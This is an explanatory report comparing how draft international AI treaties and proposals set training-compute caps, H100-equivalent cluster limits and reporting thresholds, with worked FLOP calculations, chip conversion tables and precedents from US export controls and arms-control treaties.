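# Chip units and training-compute limits in draft international AI agreements

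## What an AI agreement would count: chips, operations and training runs

Several groups have published draft treaties, or outlines of treaties, that would slow or halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, usually called frontier AI. These drafts limit how many operations a developer may use to train a model, and they require owners of computer clusters above a set size to declare the hardware and accept monitoring. No state has adopted any of them. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. It includes a commentary on each article.

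Domestic rules used training-compute thresholds before the treaty drafts did. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26. Both thresholds were set to trigger paperwork, testing and security duties. The treaty drafts use the same kind of number as a ceiling, above which a training run would be illegal.

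### Why drafters want something countable

A treaty that simply forbade "dangerous AI" would be very hard to check. Developers build a modern AI model by running an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, in response to data. They learn what the finished model can do by testing it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict those capabilities beforehand, so they limit computation instead, as "an available proxy". Testing afterwards comes too late for their purpose, because if a model could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, inspectors would have to police every use of it as well as its training.

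Computation is a reasonable stand-in because it roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the number of operations used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, and smaller errors tend to go with greater capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also describes practical advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the computers, can confirm it without seeing trade secrets. A developer who evades the limit by using less computation will generally end up with a weaker model, so the limit still serves its purpose. Other measures, such as capability tests and direct estimates of risk, track risk more closely, but they are harder to produce and most are available only later.

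In the same paper, Heim and Koessler call training computation an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models that took a great deal of it are harmless and some that took little could be dangerous. They therefore want it used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and argue that it should not generally determine by itself which safeguards a developer must adopt. A treaty ceiling goes further by using a computation figure to limit training itself. MIRI's researchers defend this on the grounds that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system and a ceiling set too high could be disastrous, so a cautious guess is the right response. Their draft also lets its technical body authorise exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The position is coherent, but it rests more on an attitude to uncertainty than on evidence that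 any particular ceiling separates safe training from dangerous training.

The case for counting chips is stronger. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that make chips governable: inspectors can detect them, suppliers can withhold them, anyone can measure their performance fairly objectively, and their supply chain is narrow. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft observes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Scher and colleagues themselves mention an emerging Chinese supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips, so the chain is a little wider than this suggests.

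Numerical caps also have a long record in arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties and argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative terms.

### A total and a speed

All the drafts use two quantities with almost the same name, FLOP and FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. FLOP (floating-point operations) is the total amount of arithmetic a job took, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is how fast a chip or a cluster can work. The two are related in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Heim and Koessler give the example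 of an NVIDIA A100, an older chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at that speed for a week.

A ceiling on training has to count total operations, because a slow cluster given long enough will do as much arithmetic as a fast one. A rule about who must register hardware has to use operations per second, because a chip has a speed whether or not anyone has trained anything on it. The 2023 US executive order used both measures. It set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models, and it required reporting on any single data centre whose networked machines exceeded 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of the chips described next.

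### The H100, number formats and utilization

The drafts measure speed against one product, the NVIDIA H100. NVIDIA (2022) introduced it as a data-centre processor with 80 billion transistors on just over 8 square centimetres of silicon. It is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a type of chip first built for drawing images but also well suited to the matrix multiplication that makes up most of AI training. The version used in the MIRI draft has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. MIRI puts the capacity of one H100 at three to ten times that of most consumer PC hardware, and likens sixteen to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

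An H100's speed depends on how many bits (binary digits) it uses to store each number. A 32-bit format keeps more significant figures and covers a wider range than a 16-bit format, which keeps more and covers a wider range than an 8-bit format. In one of the H100's two 8-bit formats, one bit records the sign, four set the scale of the number and three record its digits. Training tolerates this low precision well because it consists of a vast number of small adjustments, few of which need to be exact.

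Chips process shorter numbers faster because these numbers take up less memory, more of them can travel along the same wires each second, and the circuits that multiply them need less silicon, so designers can fit in more circuits. According to NVIDIA, moving from 16 to 8 bits halves the storage and doubles the throughput. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia’s “Hopper” GPU Architecture* lists 4-bit integers among the formats that chip makers have built into their processors, though the H100's matrix units go no lower than 8 bits.

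| Format on one H100 (SXM version) | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | FLOP in a day at 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 67 | 2.9 × 10^18 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 989 | 4.3 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 1,979 | 8.5 × 10^19 |

The large increase from the first row of the table to the second comes more from the matrix units, which are specialised circuits, than from the shorter format. Going from 16 to 8 bits simply doubles the figure.

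NVIDIA's specification table gives 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit work, twice the figure above, because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which half of the model's parameters, in a fixed pattern, are zero and the chip skips them. *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, from the chip-rental company Spheron, lists both speeds, 989 for ordinary ("dense") arithmetic and 1,979 with sparsity. Using the larger figure in a treaty would double the size of the unit, and with it the size a cluster could reach without having to be registered.

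Even the dense figure is a maximum that no real job sustains. A workload's utilization is the share of peak speed it achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for training language models, based on a 2022 source. Chips lose time mainly while waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier steps in the calculation.

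### The operations formula

With these pieces in hand, the basic formula is short:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Take one H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization for a day, which has 86,400 seconds:

1 × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.5 × 86,400 s ≈ 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP

At 20% utilization the same chip performs 1.7 × 10^19 operations in a day, and at 60% it performs 5.1 × 10^19. An inspector who knows only that a cluster of a certain size ran for a month can therefore calculate the most it could have done, but can estimate what it actually did only to within a factor of about three. The MIRI paper uses 50% in its calculations and describes the assumption as realistic but optimistic. For a treaty, it is safer to err high, because a low figure would understate what an unregistered cluster could do.

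There is a second way to reach the total, from the model rather than the machine. Language models read text in fragments called tokens. Passing one token through the model costs about two operations for each active parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations for every parameter and every token:

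**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Erben and colleagues try this on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A fuller calculation, which allows for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. The first formula can check this result. At 50% utilization, 16,384 H100s perform about 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day and would reach the shortcut's total in about 54 days; at 40%, they would need about 68. Erben and colleagues report that large training runs usually take two to four months, and both figures fall in or near that range.

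The two methods seldom disagree by more than a factor of two, so checking one against the other gives some protection against a false declaration. The hardware method needs only a record of chips, hours and utilization, while the other requires the size of the model and of its training data, which companies guard closely. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use the hardware method, partly for this reason. Rivals negotiating a treaty would have even more reason to prefer it. Both methods give approximations, and Erben and colleagues suggest that rules based on these totals could allow a margin of error.

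### Which operations belong to training

To count the operations in a training run, an agreement must define where the run begins and ends, and the stages of a model's life do not divide very neatly. The first stage is pre-training, a long, expensive run in which a model processes a huge body of general data and its parameters move from their starting values to useful ones. Post-training is further training, for example to make the model follow instructions or work through mathematical problems. In inference, the finished model is run to produce output. The parameters change during pre-training and post-training but stay fixed during inference. Scher and colleagues base their legal definition on this difference, defining a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters.

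The importance of the later phases has changed quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, since fine-tuning, the most common kind of post-training, usually took around 1% as many operations, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They acknowledged that enhancements after pre-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, proposed counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. They reported that the correlation between pre-training computation and capability had weakened. Developers were using existing models to write training data for new ones, and had begun to release systems, such as OpenAI's o1, that improve their answers by doing more computation when they are used.

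Inference also complicates the count of chips. Answering one question takes very little computation compared with a training run, but popular services answer enormous numbers of them, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reported in 2024 that inference took up the majority of all AI computation. Because the same chips do both jobs, much of a register of large clusters will consist of machines that are only answering users' questions, and inspectors would need a way to tell this work from training.

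### The drafter's questions

The nearest precedent for adding up and limiting different things in this way is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer. Its parties combined many chemicals into one weighted total and then cut that total on a schedule.

Anyone drafting an AI agreement using the published texts as models has to make a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The first are which unit to use for adding unlike chips together and which operations count towards a training run. The drafter then has to decide how high to set the training cap and how large a cluster may grow before its owner must register it. Other questions are what dangerous work would fall outside both limits, who may change the limits as algorithms and chips improve, and how quickly they may do so. The drafter also has to consider whether an AI agreement could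 adopt the ozone treaty's measured baseline and timetable of reductions, which a fixed ceiling lacks.

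## The published drafts and the numbers they set

Five texts from 2023 to 2025 use the same measures for different purposes. Three are written as full treaties with numbered articles, and would ban training runs smaller than some that companies had already completed. The fourth, a long essay, argues for a ceiling that would allow useful AI tools but stop the more powerful systems that may follow them. The fifth is an outline in which passing a threshold triggers an audit, and the auditors may then halt the work. A number that is sensible for one of these purposes may be far too low or too high for another.

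### Bans below the existing frontier

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest of the five drafts. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another 2023 proposal, for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Miotti's draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, is only a few pages long and would enter into force sixty days after a second state ratified it. Its stated aim, in the preamble, is that nobody should create human-level AI or superintelligence until the international community is confident of controlling it.

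The treaty sets two thresholds, both counted in training operations. States would prohibit any AI system above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Anyone developing or using a system between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards. Miotti's examples include information security, estimates of the probability of an accident, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Each state would decide the content of these rules. A separate paragraph bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation their training took, so a system trained with 10^23 FLOP that matched people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks would also be illegal.

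The upper ban covers the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold, with no exception for models that already exist. MIRI identifies GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as the first model estimated to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP, over ten times the limit. A state that joined Miotti's treaty in its first year would therefore have had to withdraw a product that the public was already using. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights (the model's parameters) of many of these for anyone to download and run, and Scher and colleagues do not think it feasible to stop people from using such models. Everyone who had kept a copy would be in breach of a possession ban from the first day.

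Miotti defines "advanced hardware" as chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold, the lower threshold of 10^21 operations, and would have states report the amount and location of large concentrations of it. One H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed performs that many operations in about 23 days, so a single chip seems to meet the definition. (Miotti counts in 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting shorter formats, so the exact time is uncertain.) Because the definition excludes very little hardware, the reporting requirement depends on what counts as a "large" concentration, and he gives no number. A future agency might set one, but his treaty only commits states to negotiate in good faith about creating that agency. The same agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence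 safely.

Two years later came a much longer text. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a book arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, is the treaty text that accompanies it. Its drafters introduce themselves as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they present their numbers as best guesses that need further study. MIRI's technical governance team published its own version, the paper by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025. The two share most of their wording and all their main limits:

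- a ban on any training run above 10^24 FLOP;
- a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP;
- advance reporting of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP;
- declaration and monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity.

These texts deal with existing models through a separate limit on post-training. The If Anyone Builds It draft classes all further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. The model's owner could keep running it and make modest adjustments, but could not use a large new training run to make it much more capable. Miotti would outlaw the existing models, while the later drafters would in effect freeze them near their present abilities. Scher and colleagues describe the purpose as halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications, and they are prepared for the halt to last decades. Their suggested conditions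 for ending it include a research field with a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and agreement among experts that the methods work for superintelligence.

In both drafts, a state that discovers a training run above the upper limit must report and stop it, and the run may resume only if the international body approves. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A later article permits member states to sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware involved if there is credible evidence of such an aim. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft by Scher and colleagues also leaves open the use of force, and has the treaty's council review whether each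 use was necessary and proportionate.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP acquires extra duties. Under the book-site draft, a developer who passes a tenth of that, 10^24 FLOP, creates a presumption that could end in a military strike. Its drafters call this figure a guess, which is weak support for such a serious consequence. They could answer that force requires evidence and is a last resort, and that any enforceable limit has to be set somewhere. But a state deciding whether to sign would have reason to demand far more precision about how to count operations, and about the margin of error, than a domestic reporting rule needs.

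### From the book site to the MIRI paper

The drafts share limits but differ greatly in who would administer them. The book-site draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on existing UN-linked bodies. All member states would meet in a conference at least once a year, with one vote each. An executive council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states would make most operational decisions. The five permanent members would have no veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the agency's head would need two-thirds.

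Scher and colleagues replace this with a coalition whose Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China. The council can take positive decisions only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff organisation that would track chips and training runs. The coalition has no voting conference of all the parties.

In the book-site text, a council meeting needs two-thirds of the members, or ten, to be present, and a majority of those voting decides whether a change to the FLOP limits stands. Six states could therefore raise or lower the training cap even if both the United States and China objected. In the MIRI version, either of those two governments can block any lasting change to the cap, and the other parties have no vote on it.

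Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council mainly as realistic. They argue that the United States and China lead in AI, that no agreement would work without both, and that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. Their draft also centralises fewer functions. Each of the two powers would keep checking on the other with its own intelligence services, so neither would have to rely wholly on an international staff. Scher and colleagues leave open which other countries might later negotiate a seat. Their argument is persuasive as a forecast of what the two leading powers would accept, but it is a weaker case for why the remaining states, which would take on the same restrictions, should accept limits they cannot vote on.

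The two drafts also differ in what they require at the lower threshold, which both set at 10^22 FLOP. In the book-site draft, a developer's government reports the planned run, submits the training code and an estimate of the number of operations, and gives the agency supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within thirty days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend this period without limit, but governments may appeal against excessive delay. The MIRI draft requires an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the training site, to approve the run in writing before it begins. Either inspector may refuse or require changes. They must also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list.

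Suppose a university in Brazil wants to train a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the earlier text, its government would file a report, and the university could start a month later unless there was an objection. Under the MIRI text, the university would have to host officials from two foreign powers and get both to sign off before it could start. Confidentiality has also weakened. The book-site agency would keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, whereas the Coalition Technical Body would share information about them with the American and Chinese governments to help their own verification.

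A smaller difference is the arithmetic precision used to measure the chip's speed. The If Anyone Builds It draft defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, rounded from the chip's dense specification of 989 trillion, so its 16-chip limit is 15,840 trillion FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues use the chip's 8-bit speed to calculate how long sixteen H100s would need to reach each training threshold, which halves the result compared with the 16-bit speed.

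According to a note on the book's website, the 16-chip cluster limit is twice the limit that Yudkowsky and Soares described in the book as clearly safe, but is "likely still safe for some time yet". Scher and colleagues also set the limit at 16 chips but say it might have to be lowered, for example to eight.

MIRI has continued to revise its text. One version of the training article puts the figures 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 in the operative paragraphs. Another refers there to a Monitored Threshold, a Strict Post-training Threshold and a Strict Threshold. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes this second arrangement, with the figures unchanged but placed among the treaty's definitions. Changing the numbers would then not require changing the prohibition that uses them. Scher and colleagues suggest that a real treaty might leave such details out, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of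 nuclear inspections to separate arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A conference version of the paper appeared in July 2026.

MIRI does not expect governments to begin with this treaty. In the path it sketches, they would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each country would track its own chips. The United States and China would then notify each other of "major" training runs, though MIRI does not specify how large these are. Only after that would the two countries negotiate verifiable limits.

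### A ceiling on more powerful systems

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants to stop a particular kind of AI and encourage the rest. He is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The essay, dated March 2025, revises a version he first posted in November 2023. He proposes a set of policies but no treaty articles. He argues that governments could adopt much of the programme at home straight away and build towards international agreements modelled on the control of nuclear weapons.

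He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He calls systems with only one or two of these properties Tool AI. He thinks they could deliver most of what people want from the technology, in fields such as medicine, science and education, and that companies could keep innovating and making money from them. To allow these tools while preventing AGI, a limit has to be above the computation that useful tools require and below the amount that would produce the dangerous combination of all three properties.

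Aguirre proposes "hard caps" on the computation used to train a model and on the computation used to run it. The second cap would in effect limit how fast a model can work, because he worries that a superhuman system could work hundreds of times faster than people, too fast for anyone to supervise. He expects both caps to be enforced through law and through security features built into AI chips, similar to those in a modern phone. His summary of the programme gives no figure for either cap and leaves the specification to the body of the essay. None of the three treaty drafts sets a numerical limit on the computation used to run a model.

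A count of operations cannot distinguish the three properties from one another, which is the weak point of the approach. A very large model that only predicts the weather might exceed the training cap, while a smaller one that plans and acts on its own might stay under it. Aguirre would supplement the caps with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, and would exempt developers of more limited systems from it. He would also require guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed or deployed the most capable systems. The caps would set an outer limit, and much of the distinction among systems below it would depend on the other rules, if courts and regulators could apply them.

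### A threshold that starts an investigation

In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a donation-funded group, published *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and others. The paper reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the group had proposed in *Time* in 2024. It outlines the treaty's provisions, which would cover public and private developers, both civilian and military. The group considers American and Chinese membership essential.

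The treaty would set a compute threshold above which development would remain legal but require rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. The paper's announcement gives no figure for the threshold.

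This is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, and it makes the choice of number less critical. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models undergo unnecessary audits, whereas a ban set too low would prevent those models from being built. A threshold that is too high is dangerous in either design, because a risky model could escape scrutiny completely.

The outline's flexibility makes it depend on the auditors' judgment. The institutes must be able to tell that a system is too dangerous before it causes harm. The Existential Risk Observatory cites as one precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that damage to a reactor core should be less likely than one in 10,000 per year. That goal limits risk itself, which is what the treaty is ultimately meant to limit. Nuclear engineers can estimate such a probability by studying how pumps and valves fail, but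 nobody has a comparable method for a new AI model. The Observatory proposes combining measures that governments could take now with a structure that can adopt better methods as researchers develop them. Its treaty would cover only the risk of losing control of AI, leaving mass unemployment, extreme inequality and other dangers to possible later work.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty differs less from the bans at lower levels of training compute. Miotti's Danger Threshold and MIRI's Monitored Threshold also trigger scrutiny, and MIRI's technical body could pause a monitored run that showed worrying capabilities. The treaty would apply similar scrutiny to larger runs, with no fixed ceiling on compute.

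### The figures compared

The table lists the texts in order of date. "Training" means total FLOP used in training.

| Draft and form | Quantity and number | What crossing it triggers | Compared with large runs of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023; full articles | Training: 10^24 | Ban on developing, possessing or using the system | Less than a tenth of GPT-4 |
| | Training: 10^21 | Safeguards and audits under national rules | Less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4 |
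| | "Large concentrations" of chips; no number | Declaration to international authorities | No figure to compare |
| Aguirre, March 2025; policy essay | Training, and speed of operation; no figures in the summary | Ban | No figure to compare |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2025; outline | Training; no figure in the announcement | Audits, with power to pause | No figure to compare |
| If Anyone Builds It, September 2025; full articles | Training: 10^24; post-training: 10^23 | Ban | Cap is a third of DeepSeek-V3 and 1/38 of Llama 3.1 405B |
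| | Training: 10^22 | Advance report; silence for 30 days counts as approval | 1/300 of DeepSeek-V3 |
| | Cluster: more than 16 H100-equivalents | Declared site and monitoring | About 1/1,000 of the Llama cluster |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025, since revised; full articles with commentary | Training: 10^24; post-training: 10^23 | Ban | As in the book-site draft |
| | Training: 10^22 | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | As in the book-site draft |
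| | Cluster: more than 16 H100-equivalents | Declared site and monitoring | As in the book-site draft |

The three full treaties all set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but at least two of them count operations differently. Miotti's draft counts 32-bit operations. The book-site draft counts either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. A training run exactly at the limit under one draft might be over or under it in the other.

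Many more models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by the time the later drafters adopted it as a cap. In 2023 only the newest models had gone far beyond that level, but by 2025, according to MIRI, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25. Scher and colleagues nevertheless describe their cap as slightly below the level of models near the state of the art in August 2025, and give as an example DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The description fits DeepSeek-V3, which reached that standard with comparatively little computation, but it understates the distance from the largest runs. Meta used about 38 times the proposed cap to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and the same cluster would reach the cap in about a day and a half at 50% utilization. A ban at this level would stop the companies with the biggest clusters from training large general-purpose models unless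 the technical body granted an exemption.

The drafts differ more at the lower end. Miotti's threshold for regulation is 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the later texts require a report. One H100 takes a little over three weeks to perform 10^21 FLOP and about eight months to perform 10^22. Miotti's rules would cover many small laboratories, and some individuals with a single good chip, that MIRI's would not.

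## Defining the units: H100-equivalents and training operations

Chips from different makers and generations work at different speeds, so a limit on cluster size needs an exchange rate between them. Scher and colleagues use the H100 as their currency. In the MIRI draft, one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 in its SXM version. The draft gives that capacity in two forms: 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. The formula for TPP is:

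**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length in the formula is that of the longer number being multiplied. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824.

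Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length gives nearly the same result for every format, because a chip usually doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long. The H100's 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, which matches the 16-bit result except for rounding. A regulator can therefore give each chip one figure without asking which format its owner will use.

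The number 15,824 also appears in the draft as the combined 16-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second, of sixteen H100s (16 × 989), the most an owner may keep in an undeclared cluster. It matches one H100's TPP by coincidence, because the chip limit and the bit length are both 16. The combined TPP of the sixteen chips is 253,184.

### A measure borrowed from export law

The formula comes from US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of sensitive technology, restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and simplified the calculation a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP per square millimetre of the chip's main circuitry) of at least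 5.92, and sets lower bands for some others. An H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

The density test covers small chips that a buyer could combine to replace a large one. The MIRI draft has no such test and hardly needs one, because it adds up all the chips in a cluster.

In technical notes, BIS explains how to apply the formula. If a chip handles several formats with different results, the highest TPP counts. The speed used is the theoretical maximum, which BIS takes to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros do not count. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

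Scher and colleagues adopt the formula and exclude the zero-skipping speeds, but leave out the rule that the highest value counts. This matters even for the H100, whose general-purpose units perform 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. That gives a TPP of 2,144, about a seventh of the official figure. An owner who wanted to keep more chips undeclared could argue that 32-bit was the relevant format. The draft's figure for the H100 makes it clear enough that the highest value is meant, but a treaty would need to state the rule, probably in an annex.

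BIS can generally rely on brochures because companies want customers to know how fast their chips are. A state-owned factory that supplied only its own government would not have that reason to publish accurate figures, so inspectors under a treaty might have to measure some chips themselves.

TPP is at least the third formula that US officials have used to rate computing hardware for export. The earlier ones rated whole computers. Until 2006 the government used "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Federal Register notice *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that it was dropped because officials from four departments concluded that it had fallen behind computer design. It gave similar ratings to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and to specially ordered high-performance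 machines, which mattered more for national security. It also counted operations on short numbers, a capability that the notice describes as having become commonplace.

The replacement, "adjusted peak performance", weights a machine's speed according to its type of processor. BIS still used it in the 2023 rule to control the technology for developing and producing powerful computers, with a limit of 24 trillion weighted operations per second. Since 2006, AI developers have made heavy use of the short number formats that officials then considered commonplace, and TPP counts those formats again. The H100-equivalent could also become a poor measure if the kind of work that chips do changes.

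Adding up the TPP of many chips, as the MIRI draft does for clusters, also has a precedent. In its February 2025 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters send a single recipient chips with a total TPP of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year, equivalent to 1,700 H100s. The regulations also require applicants for AI chip licences to state the total TPP of each item they want to export, according to an unofficial copy that CustomsMobile checked for updates in August 2026. Companies therefore already do most of the calculations that a treaty register would require.

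### Converting other chips

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by 15,824. The table converts five chips, using their 16-bit speeds. The figures for the NVIDIA H200 and the AMD MI325X come from *BIS Reverses Course* by Introl, a company that sells data-centre services. Those for Huawei's chips come from *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). The last column gives the smallest number of chips whose combined speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents.

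| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | TPP | H100-equivalents | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 51 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 16 or 17 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 1.31 | 13 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 | 5,120 | 0.32 | 50 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 12,800 | 0.81 | 20 |

Whether sixteen H200s exceed the limit depends on rounding. Introl gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second, while the draft uses 989 for the H100. At 989.5, sixteen H200s have a total TPP of 253,312, which is 128 over the limit. Sixteen H100s also exceed it if their owner calculates TPP from the 8-bit speed, so the draft, read literally, could ban the cluster it was supposed to allow. A rounding rule would solve this.

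Huawei's chips are harder to convert to H100-equivalents. You et al. found published speeds for versions of the Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. An owner could have 56 of these chips without exceeding the speed limit at the lower figure, but only 39 at the higher one. They found no published 8-bit speed for the newer 910C, so they assumed it was about twice the 16-bit speed.

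Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, also uses H100-equivalents (You et al.), but compares chips by their maximum 8-bit speed without zero-skipping. This gives the same result as TPP for chips that run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and Epoch's data also make an A100 worth about 0.32 of an H100. The results differ for chips that run no faster at 8 bits. Epoch rates Google's TPU v3 at 123 trillion operations per second, or 0.062 of an H100. If 123 trillion is also its 16-bit speed, its TPP is 1,968, which makes it 0.124 of an H100. Under a limit of the same number of H100-equivalents, an owner could therefore have twice as many of these chips with Epoch's unit as with the MIRI draft's.

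This does little harm in Epoch's own work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips sold worldwide total more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to January 2026. Epoch builds such totals from company revenues, prices and analysts' reports, and puts Huawei's 2025 output at 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. Counting a few old chips at half their value would make a difference smaller than that uncertainty. Under a treaty, the same difference could determine whether an owner had broken the law, so negotiators who started from Epoch's totals would have to check which definition they were based on.

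Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they rely on total capacity for clusters. Monitoring applies if the chips could be configured to train or run AI and together exceed the limit, regardless of how the maker labels them. BIS, by contrast, exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

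### The memory and networking tests

The draft uses the term "covered chip cluster" for a set of chips that the owner must keep at a declared and monitored site. A set of chips can qualify through its speed, or by having more accelerator memory than sixteen H100s. Accelerator memory is attached directly to the AI chips and holds a model's parameters and the intermediate results of calculations. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the limit is 1,280 gigabytes.

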